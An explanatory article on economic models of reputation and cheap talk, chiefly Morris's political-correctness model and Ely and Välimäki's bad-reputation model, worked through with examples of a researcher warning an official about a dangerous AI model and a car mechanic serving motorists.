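# Why honest advisers hold back true warnings: the political-correctness and bad-reputation models

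## What problem do these models describe, and what must a reader know first?

Political-correctness and bad-reputation models are economic models of an adviser who knows something useful and wants the listener to decide well, but has a reason to hold back a true warning because an adviser with an agenda would have given the same one. Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) showed that the adviser's words can stop conveying information as a result. Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) showed that people may stop consulting the adviser altogether.

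Suppose a government official must decide whether a company may release a new AI model. He asks a researcher who has tested it whether it is dangerous, and her evidence indicates that it is. The official cannot repeat her tests, and he knows that some researchers call every new model dangerous, whatever they find. If she warns him, he has to judge from that warning both how likely the model is to be dangerous and how likely she is to be someone who always warns.

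The models have two kinds of adviser and two messages. An honest adviser wants the decision that the listener would want if he had her information. A biased adviser wants one particular decision whatever the facts, in this case a blocked release. Either can send a warning (message 1, danger) or an all-clear (message 0, no danger). "Honest" describes only what the adviser wants, so an honest adviser can still lie, and the models show when she would.

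### Two beliefs from one message

Suppose the official thinks danger and safety are equally likely before the researcher speaks. He also thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that she is honest, which is her reputation, λ. An honest researcher's evidence points to the truth 80 per cent of the time, which is her signal accuracy, γ. For now, we assume that honest researchers report what they find and that biased ones always warn.

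In 400 such consultations, the model would be dangerous in 200 and safe in 200. When it is dangerous, honest researchers handle 150 consultations and warn in 120, while biased researchers handle the other 50 and warn in all of them, for a total of 170 warnings. When it is safe, honest researchers warn by mistake in 30 consultations and biased ones warn in 50, for a total of 80. The official therefore hears 250 warnings, of which 170 are correct, so a warning should raise his belief that the model is dangerous from 50 to 68 per cent. Honest researchers gave 150 of the 250 warnings, so his belief that this researcher is honest should fall from 75 to 60 per cent.

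Only honest researchers give an all-clear, so giving one raises the speaker's reputation to 100 per cent and lowers the probability of danger to 20 per cent.

Both results come from Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. After a warning, the probability of danger is (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ), an expression that Morris derives for the last round of his model. The same set-up gives λ / (2 − λ) as the probability that the speaker is honest. Accuracy drops out of this second expression because danger and safety are equally likely at the start, so an honest researcher warns half the time however good her evidence is. With accuracy held at 80 per cent, the two formulas give:

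| Reputation before the warning | Probability of danger after it | Reputation after it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 75% | 68% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 33% |
| 25% | 54% | 14% |

The middle column shows why an adviser might care about the right-hand column. The same evidence, reported in the same words, shifts the official's belief by 30 percentage points if he fully trusts the researcher and by about 4 if he mostly distrusts the researcher.

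A warning lowers the researcher's reputation even when the official already expects danger. If the official had begun 90 per cent sure of danger, a warning would still have cut the researcher's reputation from 75 to about 69 per cent, because an honest researcher sometimes gives an all-clear and a biased one never does. Under other theories of trust, such a warning would raise the researcher's reputation. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by Bovens and Hartmann in which an unreliable source in effect flips a coin. A plausible claim then raises the listener's trust in the speaker, since a coin would have produced it only half the time. The effect of a message on the speaker's reputation therefore depends on how the listener thinks untrustworthy people behave.

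There is some evidence that people revise their belief about a claim and their opinion of the speaker at the same time. Collins and colleagues gave participants claims that were either expected (a severe cough needs plenty to drink) or surprising (a severe cough needs valium) and attributed them to more or less reliable speakers. Participants gave more weight to reliable speakers and thought less of a speaker who had said something surprising. That study concerns general unreliability, but the official suspects a bias in a particular direction. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) illustrates the difference with a politician who keeps defending party policies that have plainly failed. Listeners expect this politician to praise a party policy that succeeded, because they have inferred a bias towards the party. If they had concluded only that the politician was unreliable,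 they would expect the next claim to be wrong too, and so would expect criticism of the successful policy.

Young and de‐Wit built this into a Bayesian model in which a fully biased source calls a claim it favors true regardless of the facts, much like the adviser who always warns. In two studies, the model predicted how participants revised their views of a claim and of its source. The participants judged what a character in an invented country ought to believe, so the result is evidence of how people reason about testimony, and weaker evidence of what they do when a decision of their own depends on it.

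### Cheap talk, equilibrium and babbling

The researcher's warning is what economists call cheap talk, a message that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and that the listener cannot check when he hears it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still have a large indirect effect on payoffs, since people act on what they hear. Whether they should act on a message depends on what the speaker wants.

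In one example, a firm can offer an applicant, Sally, a demanding job or an undemanding one, but doesn't know how able she is. In the first version, Sally would be bored by the easy job if she were able and miserable in the hard one if she were less able. She has no reason to lie, so the firm can ask her and trust the answer. In the second version, the hard job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability even if she lacked it, so the firm learns nothing from the claim. An honest adviser is like Sally in the first version and a biased adviser is like Sally in the second, and the official receiving the advice does not know which kind of adviser he has.

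In these models, what people "will" do means what they do in equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour and everyone's beliefs are consistent with the strategies. In one equilibrium of the first version of the job example, Sally tells the truth and the firm believes her. In another, called a babbling equilibrium, Sally talks at random and the firm ignores her. The firm is right to ignore her because her messages carry no information, and she gains nothing by changing what she says because the firm would ignore that too. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium.

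Farrell and Rabin regard babbling as absurd in that first version, where two people share a language and have no conflict of interest. They warn against reading "equilibrium" as a forecast. The term means only that an outcome meets certain technical conditions, and an implausible outcome can meet them. Babbling becomes a serious prediction when no informative equilibrium exists. Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in *Lecture 4* of his MIT course notes, in which a sender always wants the same one of two actions, so nothing she says can be informative.

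This literature began with the case between full agreement and complete conflict. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's, by an amount both know. They found that the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into, and that more information gets through as their interests come closer together.

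An example from Wolitzky, adapted here to the researcher and the official, shows why exact reports fail. Suppose the true level of danger is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the researcher wants the official to act as if it were 3/16 higher than it is. If he believed every report exactly, a researcher who found no danger would report 1/4. His response would then be only 1/16 above the level she wants, whereas the truth would leave it 3/16 below. So he cannot simply believe exact reports. A vaguer report, "low" for the bottom two levels and "high" for the top two, can sometimes work, because she can now exaggerate only by reporting "high" instead of "low", which may raise his response too far above the level she wants. Whether it does depends on how likely each level was to begin with.

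All this applies to soft information, meaning judgement that others cannot verify, as opposed to hard information, which the adviser can prove. Formally, in Wolitzky's account, an adviser using cheap talk can send any message in any circumstances, whereas with hard information the facts limit which messages she can send. A researcher who can hand over a test that the official's own staff can rerun has hard information, and her motives matter much less. A researcher who has spent weeks probing a model and is alarmed by a pattern in its behaviour has mostly soft information. Morris confines his argument to soft information, the tacit knowledge in an expert's assessment.

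### From a known bias to a suspected one

Unlike the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model, the official does not know exactly how far the sender's interests diverge from his own. A few years after that model, Sobel (1985) studied this kind of uncertainty in *A Theory of Credibility*, where people must decide whether to trust someone whose motives they do not know. A person becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, so even an untrustworthy adviser has a reason to behave well until he can gain more by exploiting his reputation.

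Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, applied the idea to financial insiders and market gurus, and made the adviser's information noisy. Because a wrong forecast may have been an honest mistake, the public can never be sure that an adviser is a manipulator, and the manipulation can continue.

Both papers assume that the honest adviser tells the truth. Only the dishonest adviser acts strategically, sometimes telling the truth so that she will be believed later. Morris dropped the assumption and let the honest adviser choose what to say too. She can then have a reason to lie, because she also wants to protect her reputation.

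### Loury's argument

The economist Glenn Loury had already described, outside formal theory, how decent people censor themselves to avoid a damaging inference. His 1994 essay *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* starts from the observation that audiences hearing a contested claim first ask what type of person would say it, and only then, if at all, whether it is true. Loury sees more than prejudice in this, because an audience that may be the target of manipulation has good reason to ask where a speaker stands.

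The essay's core argument has three steps. The people most faithful to a community's values tend to be those who most want to remain in good standing with it. The community excludes people who speak in ways that offend those values. Therefore, when someone speaks offensively, a listener who knows nothing else about them should think it more likely that they do not share the values.

Faithful members foresee this inference and keep quiet. That leaves the offending opinion to people who really are unfaithful, which makes the inference more accurate. Loury compares this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good, because moderates withhold their opinions while extremists keep voicing theirs.

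One of Loury's cases is the 1980s debate over economic sanctions against apartheid South Africa. Sanctions might have hurt black South Africans, but the most visible proponent of that view was the South African government. Loury writes that American activists did not take it seriously even from Helen Suzman, who had spent a lifetime opposing apartheid. A university president with doubts about selling South African investments could expect students to conclude that anyone who voiced such doubts sympathized with apartheid.

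Another of his cases fits less well, as he acknowledges. Philipp Jenninger, president of the West German parliament, had to resign in 1988 after a speech that described, too vividly for many listeners, how attractive Hitler's successes had looked to ordinary Germans. Jenninger was a well-known opponent of Nazism, and nobody accused him of antisemitism. His audience may have punished him to discourage others from talking that way, rather than because they thought he was a Nazi sympathiser. The models of Morris and his successors deal only with what listeners conclude about a speaker.

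Morris credits Loury's explanation and narrows it. In Loury's essay, offensive speech is evidence of disloyalty because disloyal people mind exclusion less. In Morris's model, the biased adviser gives the suspect message simply because she wants the decision it leads to. The narrower model lets Morris derive which message will damage a reputation, why an adviser would care, and what the listener loses, whereas Loury assumes that a community finds certain statements offensive and that people want to keep its approval.

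### "Political correctness" as a technical term

Morris's opening example explains the title. A social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A racist would also advise against it, so the social scientist risks her reputation if she says what she thinks. Morris generalises this into a definition of political correctness, in which speakers have an incentive to change what they say because certain statements make listeners think worse of them. The definition is not specific to race, the left or university campuses, and he applies the same reasoning to a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba and does not want to look soft on communism. Economists still use "political correctness" for this type of model. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), for example, uses it for models in which advisers shade their messages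 to avoid seeming biased.

Morris separates a harmless version of the phenomenon from a harmful one. In the harmless version, only the wording changes. Suppose "dangerous" comes to sound like a zealot's word, and researchers who find danger start saying "I would want another round of testing" instead. If officials know what the phrase means, they learn exactly what they learned before. If biased researchers adopt the phrase too, it becomes the new way to warn, and the percentages in the table above still hold.

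In the harmful version, the listener can no longer recover the meaning. If honest researchers in the 400 consultations give the all-clear half the time when they find danger, a warning leaves the official 63 per cent sure of danger, down from 68. The chance of danger after an all-clear changes more, rising from 20 per cent to 40, because the official cannot tell a researcher who found nothing from one who found something and kept it to herself. If every honest researcher who found danger held back, he would be 50 per cent sure of danger after either message, as he was at the start. He would know for certain which kind of researcher he had consulted, but would have learned nothing about the AI model.

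## Why would an honest adviser hold back a true warning?

If only biased researchers warned, their warnings would expose them without changing the official's decision, so this arrangement could not last. Morris built a game in which honest and biased advisers both choose what to say, and worked out which arrangements can last.

### The game

The official consults the same researcher twice, about two unrelated AI models. Each model is equally likely to be dangerous (ω = 1) or safe (ω = 0), and her evidence is correct with probability γ. She gives a warning or an all-clear, and he then chooses a level of restriction, a, from 0 (free release) to 1 (a ban). After he acts, everyone learns whether the model was dangerous. He revises his opinion of the researcher before consulting her about the second model.

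The official's loss is the squared error (a − ω)². His loss is 1 if he bans a safe model or freely releases a dangerous one, and 1/4 if he takes a half-measure, whether the model is safe or dangerous. With this loss, his best action equals the probability he assigns to danger. If he is 67 per cent sure the model is dangerous, he chooses 0.67.

An honest adviser has the same preferences as the official. Her payoff over the two consultations is −x₁(a₁ − ω₁)² − x₂(a₂ − ω₂)², where x₁ and x₂ measure how much each decision matters to her. A biased adviser wants as much restriction as possible, and her payoff is y₁a₁ + y₂a₂. We call x₂/x₁ the honest adviser's future weight and y₂/y₁ the biased adviser's. A future weight of 10 means the second decision matters ten times as much to the adviser as the first.

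Each adviser values her reputation only because it determines how much the official will believe her next time, a motive called an instrumental reputational concern. The official cannot pay her for being right or commit in advance to how he will respond to her advice.

### What a reputation is worth

Morris solves the game backwards, starting with the second consultation. Neither adviser has a reputation left to protect at that point, so an honest adviser reports her evidence and a biased one warns regardless of hers. The official's belief after a warning is (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ), as before. Babbling, where the official ignores the message, is also possible here, but Morris sets it aside because neither adviser would then care what the official thought of her after the first consultation.

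For an honest adviser, Morris's expression for the expected loss in this last round simplifies to

γ(1 − γ) + ½ [(2γ − 1)(1 − λ) / (2 − λ)]²

The first term is the error that remains because her evidence is imperfect. The second is the loss caused by the official's doubts about her. Morris's examples use an accuracy of 75 per cent. At that accuracy, the total loss is 0.1875 if the official trusts the adviser completely, and it approaches 0.219 as his trust falls towards zero. A reputation is therefore worth at most about 0.031 to her, multiplied by the importance of the second decision.

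That is not much, for two reasons. First, half the time she will have good news to report, and the official will believe an all-clear in the last round whatever her reputation, because only honest advisers give one. Second, when she does have to warn him, his moderate disbelief does little harm, because the loss is the squared error. If he ends up 65 per cent sure of danger when he ought to be 75 per cent sure, the expected loss rises by only 0.01.

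A biased adviser values reputation for a different reason. She will certainly warn in the last round, and the official's belief after her warning will range from 50 to 75 per cent, depending on how much he trusts her.

### A true warning still lowers reputation

In the first consultation, both advisers consider how their advice will affect the second. Suppose for now that an honest adviser tells the truth. A biased adviser cannot always do the same in equilibrium. If she did, her messages would look the same as an honest adviser's, a warning would not hurt her reputation, and she would do better by warning every time. So she warns whenever she finds danger, and also with some probability ν > 0 when she finds none.

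Bayes's rule then gives the adviser's reputation after each combination of message and truth. The last column of the table uses a starting reputation of 80 per cent, an accuracy of 75 per cent and a biased adviser who always warns (ν = 1).

| Message | Truth | Reputation afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Dangerous | λγ / [λγ + (1 − λ)(γ + (1 − γ)ν)] | 75% |
| Warning | Safe | λ(1 − γ) / [λ(1 − γ) + (1 − λ)(1 − γ + γν)] | 50% |
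| All-clear | Dangerous | λ / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − ν)] | 100% |
| All-clear | Safe | λ / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − ν)] | 100% |

Counting 400 consultations as before gives the same figures. Honest researchers give 120 of the 160 correct warnings (75 per cent) and 40 of the 80 false alarms (50 per cent). Of the 240 warnings, 160 are correct, so an official who hears a warning is 67 per cent sure of danger before the truth comes out.

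A researcher who warned of a real danger therefore ends up with a worse reputation than she started with, while one who missed it ends up with a perfect reputation. The official's judgment is reasonable. When a model is dangerous, honest researchers warn 75 per cent of the time and biased researchers always warn, so a warning is evidence of bias even after it has proved right.

Morris's first proposition shows that this does not depend on the numbers, or on the assumption that honest advisers always tell the truth. In any informative equilibrium of the first consultation:

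- An honest adviser always gives the all-clear when she finds no danger, and warns at least some of the time when she finds it.
- A biased adviser warns more often than an honest one.
- An all-clear raises the adviser's reputation and a warning lowers it, whatever the truth turns out to be.

Most of the proposition follows from the biased adviser's incentives. If she warned no more often than an honest adviser, a warning would not hurt anyone's reputation. It would also get her the restriction she wants, so she would warn every time, which contradicts the assumption that she warns no more often. She must therefore warn more often than an honest adviser, and by Bayes's rule, a warning makes whoever gives it seem more likely to be biased. The warning's truth affects only the size of the damage to the adviser's reputation, which in the example is 5 percentage points if the warning is right and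 30 if it is wrong.

Meng (2015), in *Analyst Reputation, Communication, and Information Acquisition*, applies the model to stock analysts whom investors suspect of always wanting them to buy. Meng points out that everyone in Morris's game has equally good evidence and cannot gather more, so an honest adviser can build a reputation only by avoiding the message that biased advisers favour.

The proposition also implies that an honest adviser who has found nothing never raises a false alarm, because it would damage both the current decision and her reputation. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, proved that this holds in any two-period version of their extended game, even with a third kind of adviser who tells the truth compulsively. It can fail with three periods, because a biased adviser may give truthful all-clears to pass for the compulsive truth-teller,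 and an honest one may raise a false alarm to show that she is not a biased adviser doing this.

### When does an honest adviser hold back?

If an honest adviser finds danger but gives the all-clear, the official makes a worse decision today. But if she warns him, he will discount her next warning, so she has to weigh one harm against the other.

This calculation applies Morris's formulas to the numbers in the example. Given her evidence, the adviser thinks danger is 75 per cent likely. A warning leads the official to choose 0.67, for an expected loss of 0.75 × (0.33)² + 0.25 × (0.67)², or about 0.194. An all-clear leads him to choose 0.25, for an expected loss of 0.75 × (0.75)² + 0.25 × (0.25)², or about 0.438. Telling the truth today is therefore worth about 0.243 times x₁.

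If she gives the all-clear, she enters the second consultation with a perfect reputation. If she warns, she expects her reputation to be 75 per cent if she proves right, which has a probability of 0.75, and 50 per cent if she proves wrong. Doubts about her would add 0.005 to her expected loss in the first case and 0.0139 in the second. On average, a warning adds 0.0072 multiplied by x₂ to her expected loss.

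Dividing 0.243 by 0.0072 gives about 34. She can be expected to tell the truth unless the later decision matters more than 34 times as much to her as the present one. The same calculation for other starting reputations gives:

| Reputation at the start | Belief in danger after a warning | Reputation after a correct warning | Reputation after a false alarm | Truth-telling fails above a future weight of |
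|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73% | 93% | 83% | 240 |
| 80% | 67% | 75% | 50% | 34 |
| 50% | 58% | 43% | 20% | 12 |
| 20% | 53% | 16% | 6% | 7 |

Advisers whom people already suspect are the easiest to silence. They have more to gain from clearing their name, and their warnings do less good because the official barely reacts. A researcher whom almost everyone trusts can warn with little risk, because with noisy evidence no single message can damage her reputation much. Morris also shows that as λ approaches 1, the weight she must place on the future before she stays silent grows without bound.

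Even the lower thresholds are high, since an adviser with a reputation of 50 per cent would have to care 12 times as much about the next decision as about this one. On these numbers, the wish to be believed later would silence an honest adviser only if the present decision were minor compared with the next. But Morris shows that both of his propositions hold for any payoff that rises with reputation, and real advisers have other reasons to want a good reputation. He mentions a political adviser with ambitions for office, a supervisor hoping for a pay rise and an investment adviser who wants to be rehired. A researcher who might lose a job or a grant over a warning could hold back at much lower thresholds than those in the table.

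### The biased adviser's patience matters too

These thresholds assume that a biased adviser always warns. Morris found that she does, at this accuracy, if the two decisions matter equally to her. With a starting reputation of 80 per cent, his formulas imply that she always warns until her future weight exceeds about 2.8. Above that, she sometimes gives a truthful all-clear, sacrificing some influence now to have more later. She does this mainly when her reputation is middling. When it is very low or very high, one message will hardly change it, so she lies most of the time.

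The biased adviser's restraint gives an honest adviser less reason to hold back a true warning. Suppose the later decision matters ten times as much to the biased adviser as the present one. Starting from the same 80 per cent, the formulas imply that she raises a false alarm in only about 29 per cent of the cases in which she finds no danger. A correct warning now lowers the speaker's reputation to 78 per cent, and an all-clear raises it only to 85 per cent. An honest adviser therefore gains little by holding back, and tells the truth up to a future weight of about 95, instead of 34.

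If honest and biased advisers give the future the same weight, truth-telling remains an equilibrium however large that weight is. This too is a calculation from Morris's squared-error formulas, and it holds for any starting reputation and any accuracy. The more a biased adviser cares about the future, the more closely she imitates an honest one, and the less a warning reveals about whether the adviser is biased. An honest adviser then always gains at least twice as much from a true warning today as she loses from it later.

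Morris's result holds the biased adviser's priorities fixed and raises only the honest adviser's concern for the future. Summaries of the paper can obscure this. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, describes a version in which both kinds of adviser care much more about the second decision, and reports that only babbling, or uninformative advice, is then possible. In Morris's version, the honest adviser most likely to stay silent has a long career ahead of her, and listeners might confuse her with people who badly want to win the present argument. If those people also had long careers to protect, they would be more careful about what they said, and she could speak more freely.

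### Why trying harder to look honest fails

Above the threshold, an honest adviser no longer tells the whole truth. Morris shows in his second proposition that if the future matters enough to her, every equilibrium of the first consultation is babbling, and the official learns nothing about the danger or about whether the adviser is honest.

To see why, suppose that honest advisers report only some of the danger they find. The next table, again calculated from Morris's formulas, starts from a reputation of 80 per cent and an accuracy of 75 per cent. The last two columns give the future weight above which an honest adviser would rather hold back and the weight above which a biased adviser would no longer warn every time.

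| Danger findings that honest advisers report | Belief in danger after a warning | Belief in danger after an all-clear | Reputation after a correct warning | Honest adviser's limit | Biased adviser's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 25% | 75% | 34 | 2.8 |
| 75% | 65% | 35% | 69% | 16 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 63% | 42% | 60% | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 58% | 46% | 43% | 2.9 | 0.6 |

If the official expects honest advisers to tell the whole truth, an honest adviser with a future weight of 50 prefers to hold back, since 50 is more than 34. Other honest advisers in her position reason the same way, so the official comes to expect some silence from them.

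His new expectations lead her to hold back even more, for two reasons. A larger share of the remaining warnings now comes from biased advisers, so a warning damages her reputation more. A false all-clear also does less harm, because he relaxes less when he hears one. By the time honest advisers report only half their findings, these two effects have lowered her limit from 34 to 7.5.

A biased adviser also has less reason to warn as honest advisers warn less. When honest advisers report all their findings, her warning leaves the official's belief 42 percentage points higher than an all-clear would. When they report only a quarter, the difference falls to 12 points, and the warning does more damage to her reputation. If honest advisers stopped warning altogether, a warning would gain her nothing and would reveal her bias, so she would switch to the all-clear too.

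Now everyone gives the all-clear, so giving it no longer shows that the speaker is honest. Honest advisers have stopped warning without distinguishing themselves from biased ones. They cannot recover by warning again, because the official ignores warnings in this equilibrium, and if he began to take them seriously, biased advisers would start giving them again.

Morris notes that this is the reverse of what happens in standard models of costly signalling, where people prove something about themselves by making a sacrifice that others would find too great. In those models the size of the sacrifice is fixed from outside, so a person who wants badly enough to stand out makes it. In Morris's game the signal is a false all-clear, and an honest adviser who sends it sacrifices some of the quality of the official's decision. How much depends on how far the official believes all-clears. The more often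 honest advisers send false ones, the less he believes them, and the smaller the sacrifice becomes for everybody, including the people from whom the honest advisers want to be distinguished.

If the official let the adviser make the decision, an honest adviser who cared enough about her reputation could distinguish herself from a biased one. She could choose so little restriction that no biased adviser would be willing to copy her. That choice would involve a real sacrifice, unlike an all-clear, which is only a message.

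The official does not become more lenient on average as honest advisers fall silent. In every row of the table, his belief in danger averages 50 per cent over all the messages he hears. When honest advisers report half their findings, he hears a warning 40 per cent of the time and then puts the chance of danger at 62.5 per cent. He hears an all-clear the other 60 per cent of the time and then puts the chance at about 42 per cent. Because he allows for the silence, he restricts safe models too much and dangerous models too little. He can allow for it only if he knows how often honest advisers hold back. An official who took every all-clear at face value would be too lenient, but the equilibrium excludes such an official by assumption.

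### Partial honesty

The table also describes equilibria in which an honest adviser reports only some of her findings. Suppose her future weight is 16 and the official expects honest advisers to report three-quarters of the danger they find. She is then indifferent between warning and holding back, so she is willing to warn three-quarters of the time, and his expectation is correct. This equilibrium holds as long as the biased adviser's future weight is no more than 1.8.

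With the same future weight of 16, full truth-telling and babbling are also equilibria, the former because 16 is below 34. Three officials could therefore consult equally honest and patient researchers and get the whole truth, most of it or none of it, depending on what each side expected of the other. The model does not determine which of these will happen. If people in a community have come to assume that only zealots warn, that assumption can be self-fulfilling, even though the same people could sustain full honesty.

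When the future weight is above 34, no mixture of this kind is possible while the biased adviser always warns, but some information may still get through. Morris proves that truth-telling is an equilibrium up to one limit and that babbling is the only equilibrium beyond a second, higher limit. He does not say what happens in between. His proof gives an expression for the second limit, which comes to a future weight of about 1,500 in this example if the biased adviser cares equally about both decisions. He chose that expression to make the proof work, so communication may well break down at a much lower weight. Still, in this example he proves that honest advisers fall completely silent only when their priorities are very lopsided.

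### Silence on small matters

Both limits depend on how important the later decision is relative to the present one. A researcher who expects to be consulted next year about a very powerful AI system may not mention a minor fault in this year's product, because she doesn't want to seem like someone who objects to everything. She would speak up if this year's product were the powerful one. Morris concludes that reputational concerns guarantee silence only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which is when silence does the least harm.

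In an earlier draft, Morris (1997) joked that this might explain the reported prevalence of political correctness in universities, given the old saying that academic disputes are so heated because so little is at stake. The draft also gives the example of a referee whom editors may suspect of favouring papers that advance the referee's own research agenda. An honest referee will then be tempted to speak against a good paper of that kind, so that editors will trust the next report.

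This reassurance is limited because the adviser compares how important the decision seems at the time with everything she hopes to influence later. A researcher who wrongly thinks a fault is minor, or who expects to have her greatest influence in some future crisis, will hold back a warning that was needed.

### A longer relationship

In the two-period game, the researcher's first message is her only chance to affect what the official thinks of her before the decision that matters. Over a long career she will have many chances, and in many of them she will find no danger and can gain reputation by truthfully saying so. A future weight of 34 is therefore not equivalent to 34 further consultations of equal importance, which she might easily expect over a career.

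In an appendix, Morris considers consultations that go on forever. Each brings a new decision whose importance varies at random, and both the official and the advisers discount the future. He looks at equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the adviser's current reputation and the importance of the current decision, and in which a better reputation is always worth more. He proves that such equilibria exist and that the earlier pattern reappears in them. For any reputation, and any importance of the decision to a biased adviser, the adviser babbles when the decision's importance to the official is below a certain level.

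He then asks whether patience alone can make an honest adviser lie when every decision is equally important. Suppose biased advisers are impatient and always warn. An honest researcher has just found danger, but the official almost completely distrusts her. If she warns, the official will remain about 50 per cent sure of danger. If she gives the all-clear, his belief that there is danger will fall to 1 − γ, but he will know from then on that she is honest.

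Even without the lie, she would earn the official's lasting trust the first time she found no danger, because she would give a truthful all-clear and only an honest adviser does that. The lie therefore helps her only in later consultations where she finds danger again and has not yet found safety. The chance of this is one half for the next consultation, one quarter for the one after it, and so on, which adds up to 1. So for a very patient adviser, the lie is worth one occasion on which the official believes her warning fully instead of ignoring it.

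Whether that is enough depends on the shape of the official's loss function. With squared error and an accuracy of 75 per cent, the false all-clear moves his action from 0.50 to 0.25 when she would like 0.75, which adds 0.1875 to the loss. The later benefit, moving his action from 0.50 to 0.75, reduces the loss by 0.0625. She would lose three times as much as she gained, so she tells the truth. Morris shows that for some other loss functions the later benefit is larger than the initial harm. Even an honest adviser who cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present may then prefer to lie, and full truth-telling cannot be an equilibrium.

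Morris calls the effect of a long horizon mixed. More future consultations give an honest adviser more reason to protect her reputation, but also more chances to build a good one without lying. He does not characterise all the equilibria of the infinite game. Some are strange, including ones in which an honest adviser would rather have a worse reputation, because a biased adviser with a better reputation would lie more. He shows in an appendix that repetition does not reliably solve the problem, but he does not establish how often it does.

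## How can an adviser's concern for reputation end with nobody asking for advice?

In Morris's game the official always hears the researcher out, because he loses nothing by listening, even when he no longer believes her. Many people who need expert judgement can choose not to ask for it. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) gave clients that choice and found that an expert's wish to look honest can eliminate everything both sides would have gained from dealing with each other.

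### The mechanic and the motorists

The example is a car mechanic who serves a long series of motorists, each of whom needs him only once. A motorist can stay away, which gives her a payoff of 0, or hire him. If she hires him, he inspects the car, learns whether it needs a tune-up or a new engine, which are equally likely, and performs one of the two repairs. The right repair gives her a payoff of u and the wrong one gives her −w. Because w is greater than u, she would rather stay away than hire a mechanic whose choice of repair did not depend on what her car needed.

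An honest mechanic gets the same payoff from each repair as the motorist does, and also cares about his future repairs. A biased mechanic replaces every engine. Motorists can see which repairs a mechanic did on earlier cars, but not whether those cars needed them. The probability they assign to a mechanic being biased is μ.

Suppose that u = 1, w = 2 and μ starts at 1 per cent. Suppose also, for now, that an honest mechanic always does the right repair. A motorist then gains 1 from an honest mechanic. She gains 1 from a biased one half the time and loses 2 the other half, an average loss of 0.5. Her expected payoff is (1 − μ) − 0.5μ, or 1 − 1.5μ, so she hires him unless μ is above 2/3.

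An honest mechanic replaces the engine in half the cars he sees and a biased one replaces it in all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that a mechanic is biased. Those odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 2ⁿ to 99 after n replacements in a row. A single tune-up proves that a mechanic is honest, because a biased one never does tune-ups.

| Engines replaced in a row | Probability that the mechanic is biased | Next motorist's expected payoff |
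|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.79 |
| 6 | 39% | 0.41 |
| 7 | 56% | 0.15 |
| 8 | 72% | −0.08 |

After the eighth replacement in a row, the mechanic loses all his customers and cannot win them back. With no customers he does no repairs, so later motorists never see what he would have done and learn nothing more about him. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) identify this as the crucial feature of staying away.

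The damage so far is slight, because an honest mechanic loses his business only if the first eight cars all need new engines, a 1 in 256 chance. Otherwise he does a tune-up on at least one of them, and motorists trust him from then on.

### From the eighth customer back to the first

We can now drop the assumption that an honest mechanic always does the right repair. After correctly replacing seven engines in a row, he finds that the eighth car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gains 1 from doing the right repair but never works again. If he does a tune-up instead, he and the motorist each lose 2, but he proves that he is honest and can expect to gain 1 from each later motorist. If he cares enough about those later gains, he does the tune-up.

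The eighth motorist can work out before she hires the mechanic that, whatever is wrong with her car, he will give her a tune-up if he is honest and a new engine if he is biased. Her expected payoff is −0.5 in either case, so she stays away however confident she is that he is honest. He would gladly promise her the right repair, but she knows that he would want to break the promise once he saw that her engine was ruined.

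Since the eighth motorist won't come after seven replacements, the seventh replacement would now end the business. An honest mechanic who has replaced six engines therefore has the same reason to do a false tune-up on the seventh car, so the seventh motorist stays away as well. The same argument applies to the sixth motorist, the fifth and so on back to the first. The first motorist is 99 per cent sure that the mechanic is honest and would gain 0.985 on average from correct repairs, but she stays away too, so nobody ever hires him.

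The business fails without anyone seeing a long run of replaced engines, because the first motorist foresees what a mechanic with such a record would do. That is a lot of foresight to expect of a motorist, which is a reason to treat the result more as a description of an incentive than as a forecast about garages.

Economists had mostly found that a concern for reputation improves behaviour. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate the usual result with a firm that is tempted to save effort on each sale. If customers see even a small chance that the firm is the kind that always works hard, a patient firm can work hard until they come to expect it, and then profit from their trust. The firm builds its reputation by imitating a better firm, which means giving good service. The honest mechanic is instead trying to distinguish himself from a worse mechanic,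 and only the tune-up sets him apart. He therefore has a reason to do one even on a car that needs an engine, which Wolitzky describes as the wrong kind of effort.

### How patient must the mechanic be?

Let δ be the mechanic's discount factor, the weight he gives to the next customer relative to the present one. In the critical case, replacing the engine gives him u and nothing afterwards. A false tune-up gives him −w now and u from each later motorist, a total of

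−w + uδ / (1 − δ)

The mechanic does better with the false tune-up when δ is greater than (u + w) / (2u + w). With u = 1 and w = 2, the threshold is 3/4, which means that all his future customers together matter three times as much to him as the present one. Wolitzky shows that above the threshold nobody ever hires the mechanic, provided that motorists always hire one who has proved honest.

This does not require much patience. Even if a wrong repair cost ten times what a right one was worth, the threshold for the discount factor would rise only to 11/12, or about 0.92. A mechanic who repairs ten cars a week and discounts future income by 5 per cent a year has a discount factor of about 0.9999 from one customer to the next.

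When mechanics' concern for the future is just below the threshold of 3/4, honest repair is an equilibrium, and 255 out of 256 honest mechanics win their customers' permanent trust. If they care slightly more about the future, enough to cross the threshold, none of them ever gets a customer.

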